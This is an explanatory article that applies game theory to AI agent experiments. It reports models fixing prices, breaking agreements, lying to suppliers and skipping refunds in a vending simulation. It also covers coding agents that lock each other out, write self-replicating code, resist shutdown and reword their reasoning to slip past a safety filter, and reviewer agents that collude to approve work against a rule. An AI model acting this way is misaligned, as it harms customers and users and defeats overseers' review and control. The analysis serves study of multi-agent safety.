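This comparison gives the condition already stated for n equal sellers. If they make a total profit of π a round at the agreed price, keeping the agreement is worth π/(n(1 − δ)) to each of them, and undercutting it is worth almost π. The agreement holds if

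π/(n(1 − δ)) ≥ π, which gives **δ ≥ 1 − 1/n**

The threshold for δ is 2/3 with three sellers and 7/8 with eight. If δ reflects only the chance that the market ends, the sellers have to expect the market to last at least as many rounds as there are sellers.

This calculation assumes that rivals notice a price cut before the next round. If they take k rounds to notice, the undercutter has the whole market to itself for k rounds, and the condition becomes δᵏ ≥ 1 − 1/n. Three sellers who set prices daily but take a week to notice a cut need a daily δ of about 0.94. Software that constantly checks rivals' prices therefore makes price-fixing easier to sustain.

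The calculation also assumes a harsh punishment. Matching a price cut is a natural response, but it does little to deter the next one. Suppose the other two sellers match the new price of $2.14 and all three keep it. Each then earns $6.40 a day. The undercutter gained $12.70 on the first day and loses only 10 cents a day from then on, so the losses take 127 days to cancel the gain.

### A simulated year of selling drinks

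Andon Labs, a San Francisco company that tests AI agents, has language models run vending machines in a simulation. A model playing alone starts with $500 and one machine, and has a simulated year to make as much money as it can, according to Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026). It has to find suppliers, negotiate with them, set prices and answer customers. Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2* lists difficulties including dishonest suppliers, failed deliveries and customers who want refunds. The score is the money balance at the end of the year, averaged over several runs.

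In Vending-Bench Arena, several models run machines at the same location. They can email each other, trade goods and send money, and each keeps its own balance. According to Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026), customers in the Arena almost always pick the cheapest option, so the market resembles the water example. The agents also have a tool for reporting each other's unfair behaviour.

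Unlike the repeated game above, the simulated year ends on a fixed date. If the agents know the date and care only about money, standard theory predicts that no price agreement will hold. As in the ten-round prisoner's dilemmas, the models often cooperated anyway.

### The $2.15 floor

In July 2026, Andon Labs had Anthropic's Claude Opus 5, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 compete in six Arena runs. The business magazine Inc. Russia reports that the agents knew they were writing to other AI models but saw only human pseudonyms. They could complain to simulated management, which accepted every complaint but never acted on any.

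Sol proposed the first price agreement. Drinks cost $1.50 a bottle, and Sol suggested that nobody sell them for less than $2.15. When the others agreed, Sol immediately cut its own price to $2.14. Opus 5's water sales fell to zero overnight, and the next day Opus 5 matched the new price. Sol then asked management to penalise or disqualify Opus 5 for breaking the agreement, although Sol had broken it first.

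The repeated-pricing condition does not explain why Sol broke the agreement so early. A patient seller that expected a lasting price war should have kept the price at $2.15, since most of the year was left and rivals could react within a day. But Opus 5 only matched the cut, a far milder response than selling at cost. Sol may have expected this, or it may not have thought beyond the next day's sales.

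Opus 5 proposed or joined price agreements in all six runs. It tried to divide the market by product and negotiated minimum prices while planning to undercut them on the most profitable items. It also became a wholesaler to its competitors, offering discounts only if they charged retail prices that suited it and threatening a price war if they refused. Over the six runs, it broke 11 agreements with competitors, while Sol broke two and Kimi K3 one.

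A model that makes more agreements has more chances to break them, so those counts are not rates of dishonesty. If Opus 5 made 40 agreements and Kimi K3 made two, Kimi K3 would have broken a larger share of its agreements. Opus 5's promises were still unreliable, since it broke an average of almost two agreements per run.

The agent that broke the most agreements did not win the competition. The Japanese technology site TechFeed reports final balances of about $7,400 for Sol, $7,000 for Opus 5 and $3,200 for Kimi K3. Opus 5's widely reported balance of $11,182 comes from the separate test in which it ran a machine alone.

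The unpaid refunds did not decide the result either. TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* reports that Opus 5 paid customers $8.54 in refunds over the six runs, while Sol paid $655 and still finished ahead. In one run, Opus 5 reasoned that ignoring refund emails would save money and carried no clear penalty.

### Other Arena results in 2026

Andon Labs ran the Arena with other models before and after July. *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* (Andon Labs, 2026) describes the June runs with Claude Fable 5.

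| Month | Models | Runs | Price agreements | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| June | Claude Fable 5, Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 | 5 | Fable 5 proposed them, Opus 4.8 accepted, GPT-5.5 refused | Fable 5 finished last |
| July | Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6 Sol, Kimi K3 | 6 | Opus 5 took part in every run | About $7,400 for Sol, $7,000 for Opus 5, $3,200 for Kimi K3 |
| September | Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol, Grok 4.7 | 4 | None | $10,530 for Sol, $8,094 for Opus 5.5, $7,930 for Grok |

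GPT-5.5's refusals in June may have weakened the agreements between the other two sellers. If two of the three water sellers hold their price at $2.15 and the third charges $2.14, the third gets all the customers. An agreement on identical goods therefore needs every nearby seller to join, and a seller can profit by staying out. This could help explain why Fable 5 finished behind GPT-5.5, although Andon Labs did not test this explanation.

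The three sellers in September ended with about $26,600 in total, compared with $17,600 in July. This shows that sellers can do well in the Arena without fixing prices. The models were different in the two months, so the gap is not evidence that competition is more profitable than collusion.

However, Andon Labs found that all three September models deceived their suppliers, which a test for price-fixing alone would not have detected. Opus 5.5 made up price histories and misrepresented terms that suppliers had already agreed to. GPT-6 Sol kept goods it had not paid for, and Grok 4.7 had a written policy of hiding duplicate shipments.

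Four runs are also too few to show that these models do not collude. If they fixed prices in 40% of runs, there would still be about a 13% chance of seeing no price-fixing in four runs.

### Whether business training is to blame

Earlier Claude models behaved much as Opus 5 did. Andon Labs reports that Opus 4.6, Opus 4.7 and Mythos Preview formed price cartels, lied about paying refunds and used their control of supplies to dictate a competitor's prices.

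Anthropic offered a partial explanation in the system card for Opus 4.8, the technical report it published with the model in May 2026. The LessWrong review *Claude Opus 4.8 The System Card* quotes the passage. Anthropic found that training Opus 4.7 in business skills and in dealing with adversarial agents had inadvertently contributed to misaligned behaviour, including dishonesty. It left this training out of Opus 4.8 and reported that the new model did not show the same behaviours in Vending-Bench.

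Andon Labs found that Opus 4.8 fixed prices less often than earlier models but had not stopped. In one case, it accepted a price agreement and raised its prices for core drinks by about 34%. It also often threatened a price war against agents that did not keep to agreed prices. *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* (Anderson, 2026), written for the Cooperative AI Foundation, therefore overstates the change in price-fixing when it states that lying, illegal cartels, threats against rivals and unpaid refunds disappeared once Anthropic removed the training.

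The lying and the false claims about refunds did seem to disappear, since Andon Labs found no examples in Opus 4.8. So the training explanation fits the reported change in dishonesty better than it fits the cartels. But the two versions of the model may differ in many other ways. A cleaner test would train the same model twice, once with the business training and once without.

After the five June runs, Andon Labs ran 24 more in its internal business simulations. Fable 5 formed price-fixing cartels in 9 of its 12 runs and Opus 4.8 in 4 of its 12. These runs cannot show how much the change in training helped, because they were not Arena runs and did not include Opus 4.7. They do show that a model without the business training can still form cartels.

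The difference between the two models is also uncertain. If both were equally prone to form cartels, a gap at least this large in either direction would arise by chance about one time in ten. Fable 5 sent roughly six times as many emails to other agents, which gave it more opportunities to collude. But the extra emails cannot explain the whole difference, because a larger share of Fable 5's emails dealt with coordination.

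Anthropic's training cannot explain why OpenAI's Sol proposed the $2.15 floor or why Kimi K3 took part in agreements. Those models may have received similar training from their own developers. Any capable model told to make money may also notice that agreeing on prices is profitable, because economics textbooks cover this at length.

### What the models lost with the training

Opus 4.8 behaved better than Opus 4.7 but had worse business results. Andon Labs found that it sent about thirty times as much money to fraudulent wholesalers as Opus 4.7 did, including more than $9,000 in one run for a "membership". Opus 4.7 also negotiated supplier prices down to about half of what Opus 4.8 accepted.

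The training may not explain all of this decline. Opus 4.8 did much better when Andon Labs reduced its reasoning effort from the maximum setting, though still worse than Opus 4.7. Andon Labs suspects that the long reasoning filled up the model's working memory, so it had to summarise its notes more often and lost more information.

Anderson says that training agents against opponents who try to exploit them may make them harder to cheat, but may also teach them to exploit others. He adds that having another model penalise bad behaviour during training will not solve the problem if the behaviour still earns high rewards, because training then rewards agents for hiding it. Anthropic said in the Opus 4.8 system card that it was working on training that would improve business skills while keeping the model honest.

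A model that rarely deceives in other settings may still trade dishonestly. According to TechFeed, Anthropic had described Opus 5 as having the lowest rate of deceptive behaviour among its recent models only days before the Arena results became widely known. Both findings can be true, because a model may rarely deceive users who ask for help but often deceive competitors. A firm that wants to use an agent for selling therefore needs evidence of how the agent behaves when it sells.

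### Price-fixing without messages

Economists worried about pricing software well before these tests. Emilio Calvano and three co-authors showed in 2020 that simple programs that learned to set prices by trial and error often settled on prices above the competitive level, even though they could not communicate. When one program cut its price, the other punished it with low prices for a while and then gradually raised them again. The programs needed hundreds of thousands of rounds to learn this. In 2024, Sara Fish, Yannai Gonczarowski and Ran Shorrer found that agents based on GPT-4 reached high prices much faster, and that small changes in the wording of their instructions affected how high prices went.

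In a more recent Anthropic experiment, three to eight agents played a repeated Bertrand pricing game. Every agent paid the same wholesale price and aimed to maximise its own profit. When Anthropic gave the agents a private channel, they began colluding almost at once. In the first round, one agent pointed out that they all paid 10 and wrote that "a price war just burns everyone's margin". By the third round, they had explicitly agreed on minimum prices.

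In theory, collusion should be harder in larger groups, but Anthropic does not report whether it was. It also does not report the model names, number of runs or final prices for this experiment, so it is hard to generalise from how quickly the agents reached agreements.

Anthropic then removed all direct communication between the agents and reports that they still colluded by matching each other's prices to the penny on a public listings board. Matching prices alone would not prove collusion, because competing sellers with identical goods and costs also end up charging the same. The agents were competing if they all charged close to 10, but had found a way to keep prices high without talking if they all charged 15.

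Agents that run on the same model could plausibly keep prices high without talking to each other, since copies tend to act alike. If they all cut prices at once, none gains customers and they all earn less per sale. But a seller that runs on a different model may behave differently, and one such seller could be enough to bring prices down.

### Whether the models were only playing

Much of this conduct took place in a game-like setting. The LessWrong reviewer argues that the models can easily tell that Vending-Bench is a test, and compares lying to a simulated supplier with lying to another player in the board game Diplomacy. The reviewer says they would also maximise profits in the models' position.

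The models' reasoning provides some evidence for this view. Opus 4.8 justified one price agreement by noting that the simulation allowed agents to message competitors and did not list price coordination as against the rules. Fable 5 considered not paying a customer because the customers were "part of the simulation anyway".

The contest's format may also have encouraged betrayal. Andon Labs scores models by their money but also reports who won. Suppose a water seller's only goal is to be ahead of the other two sellers. At a shared price of $2.15, nobody has a lead. If the seller undercuts the others for a day, it gains a lead, and it keeps that lead if all three then sell at cost. It therefore does better by breaking the agreement, whatever the value of δ. Firms usually want profit more than a lead, so their agents might keep price agreements longer than the Arena models did, which would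 be worse for customers.

Fable 5 did refuse to commit insurance fraud, even when Andon Labs tried to get it to. In one run, it described price-fixing as "unethical and illegal, even in a simulation" but later considered a price agreement that could pass as "market stabilization". Andon Labs speculates that Fable 5 avoids misconduct that is easy to detect more than misconduct that does the most harm. The earlier Claude Sonnet 4.5 turned down collusion on ethical grounds in the simulation, so knowing that the customers are not real does not by itself make a model collude.

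Anthropic's internal tests also give a reason to doubt that models behave better when they believe the stakes are real. According to the LessWrong review, Anthropic suppressed the internal signals associated with Opus 4.8's awareness of being tested, and misbehaviour increased moderately. The tests were not specifically about price-fixing, and interfering with a model's internal activity may have other effects. But if models misbehaved mainly because they knew they were being tested, suppressing those signals should have reduced misbehaviour.

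Lukas Petersson, a co-founder of Andon Labs, accepts that the setting is artificial but argues that people usually know the difference between a game and real life, and nobody has shown that current models do. A firm's agent will also see much of its work as text, as the Arena models did. The Arena results are therefore a good reason to check a pricing agent for collusion, but they cannot be used to estimate how often it would happen in a real market.

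### When a firm's agent meets its rivals

Competition law in the United States and the European Union generally forbids competitors from agreeing on prices, even if they never carry out the agreement. An agent that proposes a $2.15 price floor and breaks it the same day could therefore expose its firm to legal trouble without earning the firm a lasting profit. It is less clear how courts would treat an agreement that agents made without any person's authorisation.

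The simplest precaution is to prevent the agent that sets prices from contacting competitors. This is difficult if the competitors are also customers or suppliers, as they were when Opus 5 sold them goods wholesale. The firm could then use one agent to trade with competitors and another to set retail prices, and block messages between the two about the competitors' plans. It could also have a person approve any contract that mentions resale prices or divides up products or areas.

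An explicit ban on price agreements in the agent's instructions might help with some models. Opus 4.8 turned down one such agreement because it was "probably against the rules", so a clear rule could have stopped it in other cases. A ban looks less reliable for Opus 5. TechRepublic reports that Opus 5 recognised that price-fixing might violate the Sherman Act, the main US law against cartels, but later moved towards similar agreements.

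Blocking messages would not stop agents from following each other's public prices. Many legal systems allow this if the sellers have no agreement, although customers pay more either way. A firm can look for this by comparing its agent's prices with its costs. If its wholesale cost falls by 20 cents and its agent keeps the old price because every competitor does, the agent may be avoiding a price war. It may also have good reason to think that customers will pay the old price, so the firm would need to test how a lower price affects sales.

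## Coding agents given incompatible instructions

Agents can come into conflict even when the people they work for are not competitors. Two people who do not know about each other may give their agents instructions that cannot both be carried out. In August 2026, Anthropic published an experiment on this problem in the same post as its pricing and job-queue experiments.

In each run, three copies of one Claude model each had a virtual machine. A Python backend, the part of an application that runs on a server, ran on a fourth machine that all three could change. Anthropic told each copy to migrate the backend to a different programming language, such as Rust, Go or TypeScript. At first, none of the copies knew that the others existed. Each run lasted four hours, and each model had 120 runs.

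Firms already use agents to migrate code. Anthropic reports that individual developers at the company migrated ten code packages in a month with Claude's help. One developer used hundreds of agents to turn a Python codebase into 165,000 lines of TypeScript over a weekend. Those agents all had the same target language, whereas in the experiment each agent's progress undid the others' work.

All the models in the experiment quickly assumed that the other agents were obstructing them on purpose. They stopped each other's programs, locked each other out of the shared machine and disguised their own activity. Anthropic describes some of the code they wrote as self-replicating malware.

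### How the runs ended

Anthropic sorted the runs into four outcomes. A run ended by force if an agent locked the others out, and by passivity if all but one agent refused to continue. It ended in a truce if all three agents agreed on a way to resolve the conflict, and the remaining runs never settled.

Most runs with Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Opus 4.6, the oldest models, ended by force or did not settle, and dozens were still unresolved after four hours. Runs with Opus 4.8, Mythos Preview and Mythos 5 mostly settled within two hours. Mythos 5 reached a truce in 98% of its runs.

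The 98% figure describes only how the runs ended. In some runs with Mythos Preview and Mythos 5, one agent locked the others out, later restored their access, and then agreed to a truce. Anthropic counts these runs as truces, so the figure is not the share of runs that stayed peaceful.

Anthropic concludes that more capable models are not necessarily better at coordinating, because they can also use force sooner. The final outcomes seem to suggest the opposite, since the oldest models did worst and Mythos 5 nearly always reached a truce. Both can be true, but neither comparison isolates the effect of capability, because the newer models were also trained differently. A high truce rate also does not mean that a model is cautious in general. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Mythos 5 reports that the model takes reckless or destructive actions for a user's goal somewhat more often than Opus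 4.8 does.

### Why costly conflict is a puzzle

Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist Explanations for War*, asked why states go to war when both sides know that fighting will be costly. In his example, two sides have to divide $100. If they fight, each pays $20 and has an even chance of winning the whole amount, so fighting is worth 0.5 × 100 − 20, or $30, to each. Both would prefer any split that gives each more than $30, such as $50 each or even $69 and $31.

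More generally, suppose that side A wins with probability p, and that fighting costs the two sides c_A and c_B, as shares of the prize. If neither side likes gambling for its own sake, both prefer to fighting any deal that gives A a share x with

**p − c_A < x < p + c_B**

The width of this range is c_A + c_B, or $40 in the example. This is the surplus from a deal, because the two sides save that much by not fighting. A stronger side can demand more, but the range does not disappear. If A would win 80% of the time, fighting is worth $60 to A and nothing to B, so both gain from any split that gives A between $60 and $100.

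With three equally matched sides, as in Anthropic's experiment, each would win a third of the time. Fighting would then be worth about $13 to each side, and a deal would save the three a total of $60.

A coding agent might calculate that fighting is worth something and giving up is worth nothing. This explains why it doesn't surrender, but not why it fails to make a deal. The agents had administrator access to the shared machine, which let them fight freely but doesn't explain why they did. Fearon makes the same objection to the theory that wars happen because no world government prevents them.

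He argues that rational parties can fail to reach a deal they would both prefer for only three reasons: they have private information and a reason to misrepresent it, they cannot commit to the terms, or the prize is impossible to divide. He finds the third reason the least convincing.

### Private information and misread intentions

If both sides in Fearon's example are certain of winning, each values fighting at $80, and no split of $100 can satisfy both. A deal can also fail when they are less confident. If A puts its chance of winning at p and B puts its at r, A will demand at least 100p − 20 dollars and B at least 100r − 20. These demands add up to more than $100 whenever p + r is above 1.4, for example when each side thinks it has a 75% chance.

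At least one of them must be wrong, so both could gain by comparing what they know. Fearon argues that rational parties with the same information would make the same estimate, so a theory of war has to explain why they do not share their information. He answers that each side can get a better deal by exaggerating its strength or willingness to fight, which gives the other side reason to doubt what it hears.

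Anthropic's agents had less reason to disagree about their odds, because they were copies of one model with similar access to the shared machine. Their instructions were the private information that mattered. Each agent knew that a user had told it to migrate the backend, but did not know that the others had similar orders. An agent might gain by exaggerating its user's authority, but would gain little by hiding that it had an order.

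Fearon's account of private information therefore explains little about how these conflicts started. The agents saw their work disappear, assumed that somebody was hostile and retaliated. Fearon deliberately leaves out such misjudgements because he wants to explain why even rational leaders would fight. The start of these conflicts looks more like a repeated dilemma in which one player mistakes another's action for defection.

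Some agents did realise that the others were following conflicting orders. They left apologies in the project's files and change history, removed their harmful code and agreed on a truce. Anthropic suspects that Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 kept escalating because they did not consider what the other agents were trying to do. Telling the agents at the start that others may have different orders would test this directly. A similar hint made GPT-4 more forgiving in Akata and colleagues' repeated games.

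Anthropic has also seen a similar conflict outside the experiment. The system card describes Mythos 5 agents that were solving maths problems when a software fault put some of them in the same workspace. Their instructions didn't conflict, but they had to share files and a limit on requests, and many of them shut each other down and tried to avoid being shut down. Some wrongly concluded that a safety filter was reading their reasoning and stopping them, so they changed their wording to get past it.

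### Agreements that one side can break

Even if both sides know all the facts, a deal can fail because one of them would gain by breaking it. Suppose whoever strikes first in Fearon's example wins 80% of the time. Striking first is then worth 0.8 × $100 − $20, or $60. No split of the $100 gives both sides $60, so at least one would always do better by attacking. An even split is safe only if the first to strike wins no more than 70% of the time.

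Administrator access can create this kind of advantage, because an agent that locks the others out first may be able to finish its migration undisturbed. In one run, Mythos Preview considered locking the others out. It described this as "potentially harmful to real colleagues" but weighed that harm against an endless struggle that would make the backend unusable.

A firm can reduce the advantage of striking first by limiting what each agent is allowed to do. If striking first no longer improves the odds, an attack in the example is worth only $30, and the even split holds. A blog post on the experiment, *The Agents Called a Truce. Why Did the Users Still Lose?*, recommends that working agents have no administrator rights.

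Some of the Mythos agents locked the others out and then gave them their access back. An agent that cared only about its own migration would have kept control, so these agents must have given weight to something besides their assigned language, perhaps the other users' interests or a general reluctance to harm colleagues. This restraint works well among copies that share it, but an agent that restores access to a less restrained opponent may then be locked out itself.

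### A prize that is hard to divide

A backend could be part Rust and part Go, but none of the users asked for that. Fearon doubts that indivisible prizes explain many wars, because the parties can usually compensate the loser, bring in another issue, take turns or draw lots. He gives the example of Mafia families that avoided internal wars by holding lotteries for construction contracts. But practical obstacles can rule out these solutions. The Franco-Prussian War, for example, grew out of a dispute over which prince would take the Spanish throne, and custom would not have allowed two kings to alternate.

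Rewriting a backend in a new language every few months would be equally impractical. The coding agents also had no money to compensate each other, although real users might be able to trade favours. The agents could have drawn lots. In the two-sided example, tossing a coin for the whole $100 is worth $50 to each side, compared with $30 for fighting.

The loser of the toss gets nothing by keeping its word, while fighting is still worth $30. For this reason, the political scientist Robert Powell (2006) argued that disputes over indivisible prizes are really commitment problems. The two sides can find a fair procedure, but the loser has to be willing or obliged to accept the result.

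Coding agents could avoid the conflict more simply by each migrating their own copy of the code and letting a person choose among the finished versions. This means doing the migration three times, which might be acceptable for a small backend but wasteful for a large one.

### Choosing a language by contest

In several runs, the Mythos 5 agents settled the dispute by testing how well the application performed in each language and letting the winner keep the codebase. In the run that Anthropic describes, the agent working in Rust thought Rust would probably win. It called its proposal "self-serving but genuinely principled", and its reasoning included a warning to be "careful not to be seen as metric shopping". Rust won, and the other two agents gave up their migrations.

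A contest is like a lottery in which the rules set the odds. In a fair draw among three agents for a prize of $100, each can expect about $33. Suppose a speed test gives the Rust agent a 90% chance of winning and the others 5% each. The other two can then expect only $5 each, less than the $13 they would expect from fighting. They should refuse the contest or ask for a different test, such as one based on which migration is quickest to complete.

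The Go and TypeScript agents ran on the same model as the Rust agent, so they presumably knew just as well which language tends to be fastest. They agreed anyway, perhaps because they thought speed was a fair reason to choose a language, even if it meant their own users lost.

Speed might be a better reason than a coin toss. But if the fastest version is in Rust, and the firm employs five TypeScript programmers and nobody who knows Rust, that version could be the most expensive to maintain. The agents can measure speed but may know nothing about the firm's staff or hiring plans. A contest they design will tend to use criteria they can test, which may not be the ones that matter most to the firm.

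Anthropic calls the contest a commitment device, but describes nothing that would have forced the losers to comply. The agreement held because they did comply, and a loser that still cared only about its own migration could have restarted the fight.

### Whether a truce serves the users

*The Agents Called a Truce* argues that the contest was a success for the agents but a failure for the users. Two of the three users lost the migration they had asked for, under an agreement they had no say in.

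However, at least two users would have been disappointed no matter how the dispute ended, because the shared backend could not be fully migrated to all three languages. If one agent wins by force, the other two users are still disappointed, and somebody has to repair the damage. If the fight never ends, nobody may have a working backend. A truce is better than either outcome. By fighting, the agents took away the users' chance to make the decision themselves.

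Many truces avoided this drawback because the agents stopped, cleaned up the harmful code, explained the conflict and asked a person to step in. Anthropic puts these runs in the same category as the contests, so the 98% figure does not show how often the decision stayed with the users.

If all three users work for the same firm, their conflicting instructions show that the firm has not yet decided which language it wants. An agent is most useful if it reports this. If the agents settled the matter among themselves, the firm might not discover the disagreement until a department found that it had no TypeScript version. If the users work for different firms, they have no common manager to decide for them, and each firm will probably want to approve any concession its agent makes.

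Anderson argues that agents which defer strongly to a group's goals are more likely to collude on a large scale, but he also warns that agents which hold on to their own goals too firmly may take extreme action or resist correction. A model that gives way in a dispute over programming languages might also accept a competitor's proposal for a minimum price. A firm would have to test the model in both situations, since a good result in one does little to predict the result in the other.

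### When to stop and ask

Asking a person takes time, so it isn't always worthwhile. Let q be the chance that the agents would choose wrongly by themselves, L the cost of a wrong choice, and w the cost of waiting for an answer. If the person knows the right answer, asking is better when

**qL > w**

Suppose that redoing the migration would cost $30,000 and that waiting half a day for an answer costs $600. Asking is then worthwhile if the chance of a wrong choice is above 2%. Three agents that picked a language at random would be wrong two-thirds of the time, so they should ask. But if they disagree about the name of a temporary file, a wrong choice might cost only $5, so they should settle it themselves.

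Not asking does more harm if the agents fight, so an agent should ask as soon as it notices that somebody keeps undoing its changes, before it retaliates. The question has to reach someone with authority over all three instructions, such as the head of engineering, because the agent's own user may simply tell it to carry on.

The agents in the experiment did not reliably stop in time, and some locked the others out before apologising. *The Agents Called a Truce* therefore proposes that the surrounding system halt the work when it detects conflicting instructions or repeated overwriting. It also points out that a coordinator could have prevented the conflict by choosing one language before the work began.

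Such a coordinator needs real control over the work. In another experiment from the same post, Anthropic had groups of 10 to 80 agents build a text-based computer game. In some runs, it named one agent the CEO and told the others to take assignments from it, but this made little difference to the results. Anthropic attributes this to the CEO having no power to cancel work or control a budget. That is plausible, but the games were bad under every arrangement, so the experiment was a poor test of whether a CEO can help.

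### Other models and real workplaces

All three agents in each run were copies of the same Claude model, which may have made a truce easier. A proposal that seems fair to one copy will probably seem fair to the others, while an agent from another developer might reject it. But copies are likely to make the same mistake about each other's intentions, and a different model might have noticed it sooner. The experiment cannot show which effect is larger.

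Mixed groups could also reward the wrong behaviour. Suppose one agent always escalates while the other two give up or restore access after a lockout. The aggressive agent will finish its migration most often. A firm that compares agents only by completed tasks would rate it the best and might use it more widely.

The results also cannot show how often such conflicts happen at work, because Anthropic created the conflict on purpose and gave the agents the access they needed to fight. With 120 runs, the 98% figure is fairly precise, but only for repetitions of this setup. Anthropic says behaviour it saw in real use inspired the experiment, but does not say whether that behaviour was the case of the agents solving maths problems.

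By June 2026, Anthropic's monitoring, which covered most of Mythos 5's use inside the company, had found no other case of this kind. Such conflicts were therefore very rare there, but they could be more common at a firm where several departments send their own agents to work on the same code, particularly if nobody tracks what each agent has been told to do.

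## Agents that approve each other's work against the rules

Agents that cooperate with each other can still defect against the organisation they work for. Suppose a firm has two coding agents review each other's changes, and each approves the other's work without reading it. Both agents benefit because their changes are accepted, but the firm's code goes unreviewed. This is collusion, like a price cartel, except that it harms the agents' own principal instead of customers.

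### Paying a supervisor to be honest

*Hierarchies and Bureaucracies* (Tirole, 1986) adds a supervisor to the principal-agent problem. A principal employs a worker and relies on the supervisor to report on the worker's performance. The supervisor sometimes finds evidence of poor work and can hide it, but cannot invent evidence. The worker can therefore offer the supervisor a side payment to hide evidence of poor work.

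Suppose a false approval is worth 10 to the worker. Side payments to the supervisor usually lose some of their value, for instance because the two have to keep them secret or use favours instead of money. If they lose a fifth, the supervisor can receive at most 8. The principal can therefore prevent the deal by making an honest report worth at least 8 to the supervisor. More generally, if a false approval is worth G to the worker and a share k of any side payment reaches the supervisor, an honest report must be worth at least kG to the supervisor.

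The principal can pay a bonus of less than 8. If it halves what an approval is worth to the worker, a bonus of 4 is enough. If audits catch one false approval in four and the supervisor is fined 12 for each one caught, the expected fine is 3, and a bonus of 5 is enough. But a bonus for reporting faults is safe only if the supervisor cannot invent evidence. A reviewing agent that can invent evidence has a reason to report faults that do not exist.

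The fraction of a side payment that is lost can vary. In *A theory of supervision with endogenous transaction costs*, Faure-Grimaud, Laffont and Martimort find that it depends partly on the gains from colluding and the accuracy of the supervision. Bac and Kucuksenel (2006) point out in *Two Types of Collusion in a Model of Hierarchical Agency* that the worker can also pay the supervisor in advance to stop looking, so that the supervisor has no evidence to hide.

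When two agents review each other, they can trade approvals instead of making payments. Suppose both hand in faulty work every round, an approval is worth 10 to the agent that receives it, and the firm pays r for an honest report of the other agent's fault. Two agents that trade approvals get 10 each per round. An agent that reports its partner while the partner still approves gets 10 + r once, then only r per round after the partner starts reporting too. By the repeated-game condition, the trade can hold if δ ≥ r/10, so the firm has to pay more than 10δ for an honest report to prevent it. With δ at 0.8, this threshold is again 8, because the chance that the favour is never returned reduces the value of the trade as much as losing a fifth of the payment did.

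### Approving work without the log

Shi, Zhang and Yang (2026), in *Emergent Collusion in Long-Horizon LLM Agent Interaction*, had pairs of agents review each other's work over ten rounds, with memory of the earlier rounds. In each round, both agents did a task of their own, such as testing a Python function or searching a database, and then exchanged messages. Each agent then accepted or rejected the other's work, under a rule that they could follow only by rejecting everything.

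Under the rule, an agent could accept only after receiving its partner's complete log, the record of every tool call the partner had made. But each agent could send only five messages of 200 characters per round, or 1,000 characters. The average log was 5,289 characters long, according to the Polish newspaper Rzeczpospolita.

An agent earned 10 points if it correctly judged whether its partner's work was correct, and another 10 if the partner correctly judged the agent's work. After each round, the agents saw their points, learned whether their verdicts had been right, and wrote a private note for later rounds.

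Across ten models, both agents accepted each other's work without the log at least once in 94% of sequences. They did so in 66% of all rounds, and Rzeczpospolita reports that it became the norm in 79% of sequences. Luo, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *PROVE*, a follow-up study, recalculated each model's results for ten of the 50 task sequences:

| Model | Rounds in which both accepted | Sequences with at least one such round | Tasks solved correctly |
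|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 85% | 100% | 83.5% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 83% | 100% | 88.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 82% | 100% | 91.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 79% | 100% | 90% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 72% | 100% | 88.5% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 68% | 100% | 88.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 56% | 90% | 82% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 49% | 100% | 84% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 41% | 90% | 84% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 14% | 40% | 86% |

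Claude Opus 4.6 was among the models that broke the rule most often, even though it solved the most tasks.

### Why accepting paid

Without the log, if the partner's work has probability p of being correct, an agent earns on average 10p points for its own verdict by accepting and 10(1 − p) by rejecting. Qwen3.6-27B solved about 87% of its tasks in Luo and colleagues' runs, so accepting was worth 8.7 points and rejecting 1.3. Counting both verdicts, each agent could expect 17.4 points a round if both accepted and 2.6 if both followed the rule and rejected.

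These agents had no reason to betray each other, unlike agents that trade approvals, because both always received the same score and accepting raised it whatever the partner did. In Tirole's terms, the worker did not need to bribe the supervisor, because following the rule already lowered the supervisor's score by 7.4 points.

The incentive grows as agents get better at their work. At 95% accuracy, accepting earns 9.5 points and rejecting 0.5. Luo and colleagues also considered a scoring scheme with 1 point for a right verdict, −1 for a wrong one, and an extra penalty λ for accepting faulty work. Rejecting without the log then pays more only if

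**λ > (4p − 2)/(1 − p)**

The penalty has to be above 11 when p is 0.87 and above 36 when p is 0.95. A firm that set the penalty for today's agents would have to raise it for better ones.

The researchers instead trained Qwen3.6-27B with a reward based on evidence. A verdict given after the full log had arrived earned 1 point if right and lost 1 if wrong. Without the log, rejecting earned 0 and accepting lost 1, whether or not the work was correct. On new task sequences, the share of rounds in which both agents accepted fell from 65% to 1%, although the agents still saw the old scores during the game. They solved about as many tasks as before and rejected 70% of faulty work, up from 25%. The training used only this game, so its effects may not carry over to other kinds of review.

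### Three routes to the same approvals

Rzeczpospolita reports that pairs of agents came to break the rule in three ways. In some pairs, the agents openly agreed that the log would not fit and that both should accept to collect their 20 points. Gemini 3.7 Flash did this in 90% of its runs. In other pairs, one agent accepted first and earned points, and the other then lowered its own standard. This was typical of GPT-5.6 Luna (62.5%). With Claude Opus 4.6, both agents most often concluded separately, without discussing it, that they should ignore the rule (68%).

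Luo and colleagues report that 98 of 100 Qwen3.6 agents wrote a private note relaxing the rule before they first accepted work without a log. After such a note, an agent that had been rejecting work accepted it in the next round 64% of the time, compared with 11% after other notes. For Claude Opus 4.6, the figures were 97% and 0%. The notes may not have caused the acceptances, since the same feedback could have led to both.

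A change to the reward complicates the explanation based on points. In one version of the experiment, agents earned 10 points for accepting work, whether or not it was correct. An agent that cared only about points should then have accepted more often, but Rzeczpospolita reports that collusion between Gemini 3.7 Flash agents fell from 72% to zero. The newspaper infers that the agents broke the rule only when they could justify it as serving a higher goal, an accurate verdict. Gemini may also have recognised an obvious bribe, or a test. The result is for one model, but it suggests that the stated purpose of a reward can matter as much as its size.

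### Collusion or a reasonable response

The agents' behaviour is easy to defend. An agent that rejects everything blocks good work along with bad, so the firm learns nothing from its reviews. After most rounds, the agents also read that their rejection had been wrong. An employee in this position would probably tell a manager that the rule could not work, but the agents had no tool for contacting anyone, although they could give a reason with each verdict.

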